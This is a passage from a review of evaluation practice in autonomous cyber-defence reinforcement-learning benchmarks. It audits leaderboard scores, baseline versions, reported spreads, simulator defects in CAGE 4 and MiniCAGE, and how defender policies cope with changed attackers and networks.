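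Four papers from 2026 do so, two about defenders and two about attackers. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph-based defender like KEEP with a tree search, which tries out sequences of future actions in a learned model of the network. *HC-MARL* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2026) arranges defenders in a chain of command. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to plan attacks that a second model turns into code. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers built from trained policies with attackers built from language models.

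Rice and colleagues read the tables in these four papers and the CAGE 4 leaderboard, and conclude that none of the five gives enough information to compare its numbers with those in another table. This is one team's reading, and they say they have not yet asked the researchers concerned about several points, so some of the oddities below may have simple explanations.

### The CAGE 4 leaderboard

Li and colleagues report a score of −150.03 against KEEP's −193.68 and present it as state-of-the-art performance. The two leading competition entries scored more than 30 points better, at −113.81 and −118.46. They also beat the best score that Qu and colleagues report, −131.6. After two years, published work does not appear to have matched the top leaderboard scores, and nobody outside the competition can find out why without the leaders' code.

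The leaderboard scores also depend on the entrants' wrappers, since the organizers' script adds up the rewards that the wrappers return. A wrapper is a natural place to adjust rewards for training, so it could change its defender's score by accident. For example, Bates and colleagues scaled penalties down tenfold, and Qu and colleagues gave their agents small bonuses for useful actions. An entrant who forgot to undo a tenfold reduction before scoring would turn −193.68 into −19.37 and win by a wide margin. The organizers would probably notice that, but they could easily miss a few leftover bonuses.

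There is no evidence that any entry's wrapper changed its score. KEEP's wrapper is very unlikely to have done so, because Rice and colleagues added up the simulator's own rewards and got an average close to the leaderboard score. Checking the four entries above KEEP in the same way would require their code.

CAGE 2 reported uncertainty more fully than CAGE 4. Kiely and colleagues published 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 episodes for each attacker and episode length, and Rice and colleagues note that the organizers also stated the seed. For the entry whose averages match the winner's, the interval against B-line at 100 steps is less than ±2% of the score. The CAGE 4 leaderboard gives only an average over 100 episodes for each entry. For KEEP, sampling noise alone implies an interval of about ±12 points, or 6% of its score. A later paper by the organizers adds a ± figure for the best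 entry from each of the top four teams, but Rice and colleagues say it doesn't explain what the figure measures.

### Which version of the baseline

Masukawa and colleagues disclose that their KEEP score of −202.34 comes from weights they retrained from the official repository. Rice and colleagues found weights in Trident's repository whose stored settings differ from the official ones. The hidden layers have 320 units instead of 256, and the policy's learning rate is a tenth of the official value. The repository doesn't record whether these weights produced the published score. Rice and colleagues have not asked, and they treat this as an open question rather than an error.

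The initial nine-point difference hardly matters for Trident's conclusion, because its trained attacker lowers the retrained KEEP's score to −2083.68. It would matter to someone who copied −202.34 into another table as KEEP's score. For H-MARL, Masukawa and colleagues state that they used the released weights, and the weight files in their repository are identical to the released ones.

The ranking in HC-MARL depends on which version of H-MARL is used for comparison. Rice and colleagues examined the article in *Electronics*, which contains more tables than the May 2026 preprint. The article lists a two-level team at −131.6, a three-level team at −146.2 and H-MARL at −181.62. That H-MARL score is for the "Meta" variant, in which a trained policy instead of a handwritten rule chooses among the sub-policies, but Singh and colleagues present H-MARL Expert as their main result. The two-level team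 leads Meta by about 50 points and trails Expert, which scored −129.53, by about two points, a difference far too small to tell them apart.

Li and colleagues report KEEP's exact leaderboard score. Their row for their own defender without tree search has exactly the same average and spread as the KEEP row. This could make sense if they consider a graph-based defender without the search equivalent to KEEP, but the paper doesn't discuss the match, according to Rice and colleagues. If the row is a copy, it doesn't test what the search contributes, because KEEP also differs from Li and colleagues' defender in other ways, including the training run.

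Li and colleagues also report a larger improvement than the scores support. They give it as 29.2%, but the 43.65-point difference is 22.5% of KEEP's loss. Dividing by ACDZero's smaller loss gives 29.1%, so they probably did something similar.

### What the figure after the ± measures

Readers usually take the figure after a score as a sign of how reliable the score is. For KEEP against the standard attacker, the published figures range from 1.42 to 84:

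| Source | Figure after the ± | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Masukawa and colleagues | 1.42 | Standard deviation across three runs of 500 episodes each |
| Li and colleagues | 21.07 | Standard deviation, reported for 100 episodes |
| Qu and colleagues, journal version | 84 | Labeled a standard deviation; the organizers' paper has the same figure without a label |
| Rice and colleagues | 49.40 to 83.33 | Standard deviation between the 100 episodes of a run, in four runs |

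The first and last rows are compatible. If single episodes have a standard deviation of about 63 points, averages over 500 episodes should differ by about 63/√500, or 2.8 points, and three such averages could easily be as close together as 1.42. Masukawa and colleagues explain what their figure is, so readers can do this conversion. It almost certainly leaves out differences between training runs, since three retrained versions of KEEP would be unlikely to agree so closely.

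The 21.07 figure is harder to explain. It is less than half the smallest value that Rice and colleagues measured for the released weights with the same number of episodes and the same attacker. A spread that large would be normal if each average covered about nine episodes, but that is a guess. Rice and colleagues haven't asked Li and colleagues about it.

The 43.65-point lead over KEEP probably holds under either estimate of the spread. It is about 15 standard errors using the published spreads, and about five if both defenders vary as much as KEEP did in the audit. But these figures don't show that tree search is the better method, because chance differences in training changed KEEP's score by up to 126.7 points.

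The HC-MARL scores come from much less data. The journal version averages ten test runs, and in Qu and colleagues' preprint each test consists of ten episodes. If a test run is one episode and the scores vary as much as H-MARL Expert's, each average has a standard error of about 16 points. The two-level and three-level teams are 14.6 points apart, so their order could be due to chance.

The table is titled "best rewards", which could mean that its figures are the highest test averages reached during training. The preprint describes 200 training iterations with a ten-episode test after each one. If a defender had stopped improving, picking the highest of 100 such averages would add roughly 40 points by luck. According to Rice and colleagues, the published figures come from the model after its last iteration, which would avoid this problem.

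### Different scenarios and different rewards

Two scores can also differ because the defenders worked under different conditions. CAGE 4 has five defenders, while Qu and colleagues openly state that they use seven at the bottom of their hierarchy, one for each subnet. In a 500-step episode, seven agents have 3,500 chances to act and five have 2,500. This is a real advantage because a single Restore occupies an agent for five steps.

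It is also unclear which penalties their scores include. The journal version reports about 230 Restores per episode in trials where the researchers set the top-level instructions by hand. At one point each, these Restores alone would subtract more than the three-level team's reported total loss of 146.2 points. Either the scored runs used far fewer Restores, or the scores omit the Restore penalty, as happens when the simulator gets actions from the agents' own code. Rice and colleagues have not asked which explanation is correct.

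If the penalty is missing, the comparison with the two public defenders reverses. Without it, KEEP loses 109.86 points and H-MARL Expert loses 99.23, so both would be ahead of either HC-MARL team despite having fewer agents.

In the preprint, an agent earns bonuses such as 0.2 points for a successful analysis, decoy or removal and 0.5 for first discovering certain signs of an intrusion. These bonuses are sensible aids to training, but the description of the tests refers only to the average reward and doesn't specify whether they count toward it. If they do, a hundred rewarded analyses would add 20 points before weighting.

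An experiment by Qu and colleagues undercuts their own explanation. Their policy combines a neural network with a mask, a set of built-in rules that favor certain actions, such as an immediate Remove or Restore when the defender detects that an attacker has gained privileges on a machine. Without the mask, the three-level team's score falls from −146.2 to −388.5. That 242-point drop is larger than the team's whole lead over the baselines, and the article doesn't report how much the chain of command adds beyond the mask.

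Two baselines in Li and colleagues' table may also have had a hidden handicap. These agents, trained with DQN and PPO, score −606.20 and −597.28. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the fixed list of numbers the agents receive, which is poorly suited to changing networks. But that list comes from the EnterpriseMAE wrapper, which doesn't show whether an agent is busy. Unless Li and colleagues added a busy check, the agents probably also lost points for Restores that never ran. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP without its busy check, it sent about 150 such Restores per episode after 400 updates. A loss of that size would explain a good part of the gap to the graph-based defenders, but far from all of it.

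Shaikh and colleagues avoid these reward problems by measuring how often an attack disrupts the network, which neither the penalty for Restore nor a wrapper's bonuses can distort. They use the same metric for 18 configurations across CAGE 4 and two network sizes in Cyberwheel, another simulator. According to Rice and colleagues, theirs is the only one of the five tables with a stated criterion that excludes the reward and results recomputed from the researchers' own records.

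The table still omits the seeds, the spread and the version of H-MARL that defended the CAGE 4 network. A reader can estimate the spread, because a rate p measured over 200 episodes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/200), or at most 3.5 percentage points. The missing H-MARL version is a bigger problem because the variants' scores differ widely.

### Recovery precision

Some papers also report how often a defender's recovery actions hit a machine that needed them:

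precision = correct recoveries / (correct recoveries + incorrect recoveries)

The formula doesn't specify which recoveries count as correct. Singh and colleagues compare each recovery with the simulator's true state in the previous step. According to Rice and colleagues, Li and colleagues use the same formula and report 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero, but don't define a correct recovery.

Rice and colleagues scored the same KEEP actions by two criteria. Under the first, a recovery is correct if an intruder was on the machine one step before the action finished. Under the second, which they devised, it is correct if the defender had received an alert about that machine since last using Restore or Remove on it.

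| | True state | Remembered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP's Restores | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| KEEP's Removes | 24.1% | 53.9% |

The second column is higher because an alert, even a false one, stays in memory until the defender acts on it, so the list of suspicious machines grows when the defender is slow to clear it. In a related run against the standard attacker, remembered alerts covered on average 38% of the defended machines at each step, and only 28.5% of those machines had an intruder. The 71.6% may also be somewhat too high, since the reconstruction counts the reported result of an agent's own last action as an alert.

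Scoring the same Restores by the two criteria gives figures 26 points apart, a larger gap than ACDZero's 10-point lead over KEEP. The 61% that Li and colleagues report for KEEP matches neither figure. The lead may well be real if they scored both defenders by the same rule, but a reader can't tell what the percentages measure.

Precision also depends on when the true state is recorded. Rice and colleagues initially recorded it after each step instead of before. By then a successful Restore had already removed the intruder, so every success counted as a mistake and KEEP's measured precision was below 1%. They corrected the error and describe it in their paper.

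Higher precision does not necessarily mean a better score. In one experiment, Rice and colleagues had their scripted supervisor order a Restore whenever it detected an intruder and otherwise leave the decisions to KEEP. The precision of executed Restores rose from 45.6% to 65.2%, but the score fell from −187.32 to −520.29. The supervisor sent about 402 orders per episode, and most reached busy agents.

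Restricting orders to idle agents did not change the actions the simulator carried out in any of the 100 episodes. Precision therefore stayed the same, but the score was −192.84. The whole 327-point difference was the penalty for dropped Restores.

Even that second version did no better than KEEP alone. It gained 31.4 points by protecting the network better but lost 36.9 on additional Restores, for a net loss of 5.5 that could be due to chance (interval −21.3 to 10.1). Precision doesn't measure the number of Restores or the intruders that the defender never tried to remove. A defender that made only one Restore per episode, on the correct machine, would have a precision of 100% and lose thousands of points.

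The remembered-alert figure is no better a guide. When KEEP chose a Restore, the machines the supervisor would have picked all had an intruder, yet they score 70.1% on that measure, slightly below KEEP's 71.6%.

### Five disclosures, applied to one row

Rice and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score should state five things:

1. **Version:** the exact weights, identified by file size and a digital fingerprint, the version of the code, and whether the weights are the released ones or retrained.
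2. **Sampling:** whether the policy samples its actions or takes the likeliest one, the seeds for the simulator and the policy, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
3. **Criterion:** what was scored, by which rule and in which scenario. For a precision, this includes what counts as correct.
4. **Attacker:** which attacker the defender faced, as a limit on every claim based on the score.
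5. **Action counting:** whether counts refer to actions sent or carried out, how many Restores there were of each kind, and whether all actions went through the part of the simulator that charges for them.

The first four items follow existing recommendations for reinforcement learning research, while the fifth is specific to simulators in which actions take time. Rice and colleagues also apply the list to their own paper, though some of the information, such as the seeds of individual runs, is only in the released files.

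KEEP's row in the ACDZero tables shows what the list would add. The right-hand column gives the details Rice and colleagues report for their own runs of the released weights.

| Disclosure | Li and colleagues' KEEP row | Rice and colleagues' KEEP runs |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A graph-based method ranked fifth on the leaderboard | Released weights, five files of 3,536,882 bytes each, with a fingerprint and the code revision |
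| Sampling | 100 episodes, −193.68 ± 21.07 | Sampled actions, simulator seeds 0 to 99, four policy seeds, average −191.34, standard deviation between episodes 49.40 to 83.33 |
| Criterion | Total reward under the official protocol; precision of 61% with no definition of correct | Total reward from the simulator; 45.6% of Restores correct by the true state |
| Attacker | The standard attacker | The standard attacker |
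| Action counting | No Restore counts | 77.46 Restores sent and 77.1 carried out per episode in the main run, all through the controller |

The missing Restore counts matter most for interpreting ACDZero's 43.65-point lead over KEEP. KEEP loses 77.46 points to the Restore penalty, so a defender that protected the network no better than KEEP could gain as much by restoring machines less than half as often. Li and colleagues could show whether this explains the lead by adding a column of Restore counts.

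Even with full disclosure, some scores wouldn't be comparable. Qu and colleagues report using seven defenders, but their scores still can't be ranked against those of a team of five defenders.

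## How defects were found, and whether they were fixed

Researchers found some of the best-documented defects in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 while working on something else. Bates and colleagues wanted a strong baseline for their reward experiments, and Rice and colleagues wanted to measure how much a human supervisor could help a trained defender. The kind of error researchers could find depended largely on how they came across it.

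### Repeating a published result

When the winning CAGE 2 method scored worse than its published result, Bates and colleagues compared versions of the code from two dates, between which the organizers had fixed two bugs. A failed reproduction is a good way to notice changes of this kind, since the version history narrows the search to a few edits. The bugs were already known, so the new finding was how fixing them affected the score.

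Reproducing a result can't reveal an error that affects the original run and the repeat equally. Rice and colleagues reproduced the published scores of both public CAGE 4 defenders on software that still had all six defects they report. Their reproduction intervals are also about 20 points wide, so the comparison could have missed a change of several points.

### Rewriting the simulator

Emerson and colleagues listed the errors in CAGE 2 and rewrote the simulator as MiniCAGE. They don't describe how they found each bug, but rewriting a simulator forces programmers to work out every rule, including undocumented ones, so it is a good way to find actions that don't do what their names suggest.

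The old code is often the only statement of the rules. Emerson and colleagues note that they had little other literature to check their understanding against. Their table of decoys and programs agrees with the formal model by Hammar and colleagues, but that model comes from the same source code. The agreement therefore suggests that both teams read the code correctly, but it doesn't show that the code does what its designers wanted.

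### Examining what agents did

Records of an agent's behavior can show that something is odd without showing the cause. Claypoole and colleagues, for example, counted ineffective actions by two CAGE 2 defenders, but those actions could come from simulator errors, bad timing or harmless repetition.

Sometimes a published table of actions is enough for a useful check, even without the code. Actions in CAGE 4 have fixed durations, so the number of steps that agents spend waiting follows from the actions they complete. Rice and colleagues calculated this number for the seven-agent team of Qu and colleagues and got 2,257 per episode, close to the 2,265 Sleeps in the published table. The table therefore probably counts the actions that the simulator carried out, not the ones the agents sent. This method can't show how many actions the simulator discarded.

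### Reading the code and recording every step

Rice and colleagues compared the simulator's controller, the wrappers and the scoring script with the official documentation, and wrote a recorder that saves one line of data per step. For KEEP, each line contains each agent's raw observation, the action the simulator carried out, whether the agent was busy, the reward, and the machines the attacker held. A full evaluation of 100 episodes produces about 50,000 lines, which is few enough to store easily.

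For the first month of experiments, the researchers' scripted supervisor sent Restores without checking whether agents were busy, and CAGE 4 discarded many of them. This misled the researchers into three conclusions about supervision that weakened or no longer held once the supervisor waited for idle agents. All three came from runs against Wrecker, their harsher attacker.

| Comparison | Orders sent at once | Orders held until the agent is idle |
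|---|---|---|
| Share of Wrecker's added damage that the supervisor recovers, KEEP and H-MARL Expert | 48.7% and 14.0% | 67.3% and 58.7% |
| KEEP's score with rapid orders and with spaced-out orders | −874.27 and −680.42 | −327.54 and −490.40 |
| Score of a supervised handwritten defender with decoys and without | −1193.23 and −949.63 | −413.37 and −372.64 |

H-MARL Expert had seemed much harder to direct than KEEP, mostly because its agents are busy more of the time and missed more orders. Rapid orders had seemed worse than spaced-out ones when the simulator carried out only 14.6 of the 77 rapid orders per episode and all 77 incurred a one-point penalty. Waiting for idle agents reduced the apparent harm from decoys from 243.6 points to 40.7, but it changed several things, including the number of Restore penalties, so the table doesn't isolate a single cause.

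Reading code also turns up faults that may never have mattered, such as the one in KEEP's parallel evaluation. New measuring tools also introduce errors. Rice and colleagues' method for matching orders to executed actions at first used too wide a time window, so it sometimes credited the supervisor with the defender's own later actions. This overstated the share of orders carried out by four percentage points for KEEP and five for H-MARL Expert.

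### Reports from users

Users tend to report a single puzzling symptom. Rice and colleagues searched the public issue trackers in October 2026 and found three reports about CAGE 4 that each contain a piece of the problem with discarded actions:

- **Issue 32 (April 2024):** A user asked how to read the success flag when one action finishes as another starts. In reply, the challenge lead confirmed that the simulator ignores extra actions.
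- **Issue 40 (closed May 1, 2024):** A user reported that the simulator doesn't count Restore penalties for agents it controls itself, and noted that Restore is the only defender action with a penalty.
- **Issue 50 (February 2025):** A user reported that an invalid action loses as many points as the action the agent asked for.

Nobody on the tracker had connected these reports or pointed out that a discarded Restore still loses a point. Rice and colleagues also found no reports of the other five defects on their list, and the trackers for the two public defenders had no reports at all.

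### Why the CAGE 4 faults stayed hidden

According to TTCP, the official scoring script saves actions, observations, the average reward and its standard deviation. Rice and colleagues found that the script saves the actions carried out rather than the ones agents requested, and that it saves rewards only as episode totals. It doesn't save the mission phase or the true state of the network.

Without the first two, it is impossible to distinguish a discarded Restore from a Sleep or see that the Restore lost a point. Judging whether a Restore hit the right machine requires the true state. The mission phase matters because it changes the penalties.

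CybORG's function for splitting the reward by machine fails, and the challenge's wrappers combine the Restore penalty with all other penalties into one number. KEEP's copy of the scoring script saves no record when run from the command line.

Rice and colleagues say the faults went unreported for so long because of these gaps. This explanation is convincing for the Restore penalty but less so for the missing policy seed, because anyone who ran the official script twice on a defender that samples its actions would have seen two different scores. Those users may have accepted the variation as normal. The faults in KEEP's training program were visible only to someone who read its code.

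Saving the missing data should not slow the simulator much, because collecting the network's state to calculate rewards already takes most of the time for each step, according to another tracker report that Rice and colleagues list.

### How maintainers and researchers responded

| Problem | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2: failing exploit and false scans | Organizers patched the code in August 2022, after the deadline | Fixed in later code, but the competition scores come from the old version |
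| CAGE 2: other faulty actions, penalties and observations | Emerson and colleagues published a debugged copy and a rewrite in 2024 | Addressed outside the original simulator |
| CAGE 4: actions discarded while an agent is busy | Maintainers closed issue 32 as intended behavior | Unchanged |
| CAGE 4: missing Restore penalties for agents the simulator controls | Maintainers planned to update the documentation and probably leave the code alone | Issue 40 closed |
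| CAGE 4: penalties for invalid actions | No reply | Issue 50 still open in October 2026 |
| CAGE 4: penalty for discarded Restores, missing policy seed, incomplete records, broken reward breakdown | Rice and colleagues proposed changes and released tests that reproduce each fault | No earlier reports on the tracker |
| KEEP: repeated scenarios in parallel evaluation, faulty training program | Rice and colleagues released patches for some of the training faults | Parallel evaluation not repaired |

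A patch after the deadline fixes the benchmark for future work but leaves two versions with the same name. Bates and colleagues handled this well by giving the exact code revisions used in the competition and in their own experiments. A separate repaired copy avoids confusion with the original, but it can change too. An index page for the Alan Turing Institute's copy, CybORG++, lists eight merged changes and no numbered releases, so a paper that gives only that name doesn't identify which version of the code it used.

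Documenting a defect is the easiest response, but someone has to follow through. In their reply to issue 40, the maintainers wrote that they would update the documentation, but nearly 18 months later, the reward tables in the October 2025 version of the README still left out the Restore penalty. They may have updated another page, but an entrant would look for penalties in the README.

### Comparable scores or correct scores

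In issue 40, the maintainers said they would probably leave the code alone because a change would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. TTCP had set aside February 20 to March 29, 2024, for debugging and promised to change the code after that only if absolutely necessary, so that teams could train in a stable environment. The maintainers closed the issue nine days before the scheduled end of the competition, when changing a penalty would have been unfair to teams that had trained for weeks under the old one.

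The argument is much weaker now that the competition is over. The organizers could keep the old version available, release a corrected one under a new version number, and publish a separate table for each. This would preserve old comparisons without requiring new work to use a version with known errors.

Rescoring the old entries also looks feasible. Teams uploaded their agents as working programs, and the rules allowed at most three hours to run 100 episodes. If the organizers still have the programs, they could rescore all 14 leaderboard entries, including those whose code was never published, in at most 42 hours on the same type of machine. They would need to note in the new table that these agents had trained on the old version, since some might do better after retraining.

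Most of the nine changes that Rice and colleagues propose would not affect old scores. Documenting the Restore penalty, repairing the reward breakdown and saving more data do not change the task. Seeding the policy makes a score repeatable without changing the task's difficulty. The two changes to KEEP's code affect only future runs of its parallel evaluation and training program.

Some simulator changes need more care. For example, adding the busy flag to the documented observation would make it longer, so neural networks trained on the old version would no longer work with it. A separate wrapper would solve this.

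Returning an error when a busy agent is sent an action would not remove the penalty if invalid actions are penalized as much as the requested action, as issue 50 describes. The agent would still lose a point for a rejected Restore. The organizers would have to correct the penalty calculation at the same time, as Rice and colleagues recommend.

### MiniCAGE and its equivalence test

MiniCAGE replaces much of the original CAGE 2 code instead of repairing it. Emerson and colleagues report that it runs about 950 times faster when 100 copies run in parallel. That speed makes it attractive for training, but the rewrite may have changed the task.

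To check, they paired three scripted defenders with the attackers B-line and Meander. One defender reacts by restoring machines, another by placing decoys, and the third does nothing. They ran each of the six pairs for 500 episodes of 100 steps and compared the total rewards with those from the original CAGE 2. The correlation was 1.00, and all the rewards fell well within the standard error of the other simulator.

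A high correlation is easy to get when one of the defenders does nothing, because its enormous losses dominate the calculation. In the following invented example, the rewrite gets four of the six averages wrong by 20%:

| Invented pair | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys against B-line | −20 | −24 |
| Restores against Meander | −30 | −24 |
| Restores against B-line | −60 | −72 |
| Decoys against Meander | −90 | −72 |
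| No defense against Meander | −500 | −500 |
| No defense against B-line | −900 | −900 |

The correlation is 0.9996, which rounds to 1.00. A 20% error is about as large as the change in the winning method's B-line scores after the 2022 fixes.

The comparison with the standard error is stricter, but it is unclear what the error bars represent. If two identical simulators each ran 500 independent episodes per pair, their averages would fall within one standard error of each other only about half the time, and all six pairs would agree that closely about once in 50 attempts. The bars therefore probably show a wider range, such as the variation between single episodes. In that case, the check could miss differences of several points.

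The test also provides little evidence about the original's bugs. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, describe MiniCAGE as free of those bugs but otherwise the same as CAGE 2. If that is right, the close match means that the bugs hardly affected the three scripted defenders, but the scores would also have matched if MiniCAGE had copied the bugs.

The test would probably miss a difference that only trained agents reach. Emerson and colleagues write that their scripted agents together explore every combination of states and actions, but going by their descriptions, none uses Analyse or Remove, which the winning CAGE 2 entry relied on. Combinations of actions matter too, because a defender that only restores machines or only places decoys can't show whether a decoy survives a Restore, which is probably where the Femitter bug matters.

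Running trained CAGE 2 policies in both simulators would be a better test, though it would require translating the actions and observations. Another option is to send the same random actions to both simulators, with detection and other chance events fixed, and compare the state of every machine after each step. Emerson and colleagues ran both simulators with random actions, but only to measure speed.

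MiniCAGE's default settings also differ from CAGE 2 in ways that could make training easier. The defender has only one decoy action per machine and receives additional information on scans and decoys. Bates and colleagues nonetheless describe the actions and observations as exactly the same as in CAGE 2 and count 145 actions. They may have changed the defaults, but a reader who assumes the default version would picture a different task from the one they describe.

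### Compromises that disappear within a step

The 2026 paper by Bates and colleagues also describes a problem outside CybORG, in Yawning Titan (an abstract simulator that represents a network as connected nodes) and MiniCAGE. Both calculate the reward and the observation at the end of each step, so an attacker can take over a node and the defender can clear it within the same step without the reward or the observation reflecting the takeover.

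In the Yawning Titan experiments, the attacker tries to take over a node in 90% of steps and always succeeds. Suppose the attacker acts first in each step and the defender immediately restores the node. No node is compromised at the end of any step, so a reward that subtracts one point per compromised node gives a perfect score of 0 despite all the successful attacks.

Bates and colleagues instead count the compromised nodes during the step and at its end and use the higher number:

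ground-truth score = max(nodes compromised during the step, nodes compromised at the end)

The defender in this example averages 0.9, which is the best possible result when the attacker acts first. Whether the brief break-ins matter depends on how much time a step represents. An intruder could do little in a second but could copy a lot of data in an hour.

This results from dividing time into steps, not from a coding error. It is a case where the score measures something other than what readers assume. Bates and colleagues expect the ranking of agents to change in several of their settings and recommend re-evaluating earlier results. Their experiments compare newly trained policies, so the results don't show which published rankings would change.

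The new count also has a weakness, because it treats every machine as equally important. In MiniCAGE, policies trained with a simple reward for keeping the network clean averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for policies trained with the standard reward. But the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against the simple-reward policies and 0.03 times against the standard-reward ones. The standard rules deduct 10 points per disruption, so this difference alone lowers the simple-reward policies' score by 2.5 points per episode.

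Little can be concluded about errors in other simulators, such as PrimAITE, CyberBattleSim and Cyberwheel. Rice and colleagues know of no comparable audit in this area apart from Emerson and colleagues' work on CAGE 2. They leave open whether Cyberwheel discards actions as CAGE 4 does. Cyberwheel's developers built it after trying to extend CAGE 2. Of the six problems they found in CAGE 2, five concern missing features or limited design, and the sixth is unused code.

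### Advice on testing

Current advice comes from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking simulators against more realistic systems, blocking invalid actions, and making the effects of actions visible to the agent. It also recommends training with several seeds and measuring both the reward and what happens to the network.

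Several of these recommendations address known CAGE 4 problems. If a defender can't choose an action while busy, it never loses points for discarded Restores. Measuring how often the attacker gets in would have shown that H-MARL Expert's busy check affects its score but not its protection of the network.

Making a simulator more realistic also creates more opportunities for errors. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving actions realistic durations, as CAGE 4 does, but those durations led to the problem with busy agents.

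Hicks and colleagues praise NASimEmu, which lets researchers run the same agent in a simulator and on virtual machines through a shared interface. Comparing the two would reveal an exploit that wrongly fails in the simulator, but not a penalty for a Restore that never ran, because real machines don't calculate a reward.

The guidelines focus more on designing simulators and evaluating agents than on routine software tests, but the audit includes checks that would be easy to automate. Rice and colleagues scored one defender that only monitors the network and another that alternates between Sleep and Analyse. None of these actions changes the network, so the scores should match, and both were −6592.68. Their check that sends Restores to a busy agent could also be automated, and CAGE 4 would fail it.

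## Scores when the attacker, the network or the simulator changes

A defender that relies on a quirk of its simulator should score lower once that quirk is gone. The most direct test is to fix the simulator and score the same trained policy again, but researchers have more often changed the attacker, the network or the whole simulator. Scores can drop after such a change because the new conditions are harder for any defender, because the policy overfit to details of its training conditions, such as the order in which the attacker visits machines, or because it relied on a quirk that no longer helps it.

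When the attacker, network or simulator changes, testing handwritten and retrained defenders helps show whether the task has become harder, as it does after a bug fix. It can't show whether a trained defender had overfitted or relied on a defect, because in both cases the defender loses points and recovers them with retraining.

### A more destructive attacker in CAGE 4

The standard attacker in CAGE 4 picks a machine, looks up how far it has got with that machine, and draws its next action from a table of probabilities. Rice and colleagues rewrote six of the table's eight rows by hand to make Wrecker, their harsher attacker. These are the main changes:

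| Attacker's position on the machine | Next action | Standard | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned, subnet unexplored | Exploit the machine | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary access, subnet unexplored | Escalate to root | 50% | 90% |
| Root, subnet unexplored | Explore the subnet | 50% | 5% |
| Root, subnet unexplored | Disrupt the machine (Impact) | 25% | 55% |
| Root, subnet unexplored | Degrade its services | 25% | 40% |
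| Root, subnet explored | Disrupt the machine (Impact) | 50% | 55% |
| Root, subnet explored | Degrade its services | 50% | 45% |

When choosing its next machine, Wrecker also puts 64% of the weight on machines where it already has root. It therefore gets to root sooner and spends more time on the two actions that directly lose the defenders points.

When Wrecker replaces the standard attacker, KEEP's score falls from −187.32 to −1115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76. Both losses grow about sixfold, far more than sampling noise could explain. H-MARL Expert still scores higher than KEEP; its loss is 73% of KEEP's against the standard attacker and 76% against Wrecker.

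KEEP probably lost most of the 928 points because Wrecker makes the task harder. Wrecker would hurt any defender that lets it keep a machine for a few steps, and the best of the three runs that continued training against it recovered only about 12% of the loss. Longer training might have recovered more. Scoring a handwritten defender against both attackers would give a better estimate of the added difficulty.

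Both public defenders were trained against the standard attacker, which is also the only one the leaderboard uses. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025), written by the challenge's organizers, presents CAGE 4 as a way to find out whether teams of trained defenders are a robust solution, but testing against one fixed attacker cannot establish that.

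### An easier attacker that trained defenders handle worse

A test on CAGE 2 separates overfitting from difficulty much more clearly. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) scored six entries from their team at Apple, including the second-place entry, against an attacker that was new to all of them.

The new attacker is a small variation on Meander. Once Meander has successfully exploited a machine, it never exploits that machine again, even if the defender evicts it. RandomMeander drops this rule and exploits any machine it knows about. It wastes turns on machines it already holds, but it also retakes the ones it has lost. The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps:

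| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.0 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| Restores machines by a fixed rule | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Multi-Ensemble (second place) | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Transfer Learning | −18.24 | −24.68 |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| HPPO | −57.89 | −42.08 |

Multi-Ensemble takes a vote among 37 policies. Transfer Learning trains one policy on a series of attackers and episode lengths, Tuned PPO trains one policy on a mix of both attackers, and HPPO uses one policy to pick the action and another to pick the machine.

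All three untrained defenders do better against RandomMeander than against Meander, so RandomMeander is the weaker attacker. Yet most of the trained defenders do worse against it, and only the weakest of them, HPPO, improves. Their scores can't have dropped because the task got harder, so the policies must have learned something that holds for Meander but not for RandomMeander, perhaps that a machine needs less attention once the defender has cleaned it.

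Meander's rule is an artifact, because no real intruder would give up on a machine just for having held it before. But it is a simplification rather than a defect, and the damage is modest. Multi-Ensemble loses about 7 more points and still scores far better than the fixed rule.

### The same network with the names swapped

Wolk and colleagues also changed the network. In one version they swapped the names of four user machines, along with their operating systems, services and places on the attacker's route. In another they swapped two enterprise servers. Apart from the labels, both versions are the same network as before. A third version adds connections, so that an attacker can find either of two enterprise servers from any of four user machines. The scores add up the averages for both attackers at all three episode lengths:

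| Defender | Original | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(For Multi-Ensemble with swapped user machines, the published total is −166.2, but its six averages add up to −140.9.)

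The fixed Restore rule and the defender that does nothing scored within a few percentage points of their original results on all three networks. Retraining on the two swapped versions would add little, because a new policy would face the same problem with different labels. The losses on those two versions come almost entirely from what the policies had memorized.

The observation format makes memorizing easy. Each of the 52 numbers always describes the same machine, so a policy can learn that the machine in a certain position runs Windows or sits on the attacker's shortest route without receiving that information. Memorizing harms decoy choice most. Enterprise 0 and Enterprise 1 need different decoys, so a policy that had memorized them would order a useless one on each if the servers changed places. Swapping the servers raises Multi-Ensemble's loss against Meander over 100 steps from 19.45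 points to 45.1, while swapping the user machines raises it only to 27.6.

Wolk and colleagues expect real deployments to look more like the third version, because an organization usually knows what its machines run but not every path between them. In that version the damage is small and comes from B-line, which can use the new connections as shortcuts. Meander takes over all the user machines anyway, and the scores against it hardly change.

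### Defenders that read the network as a graph

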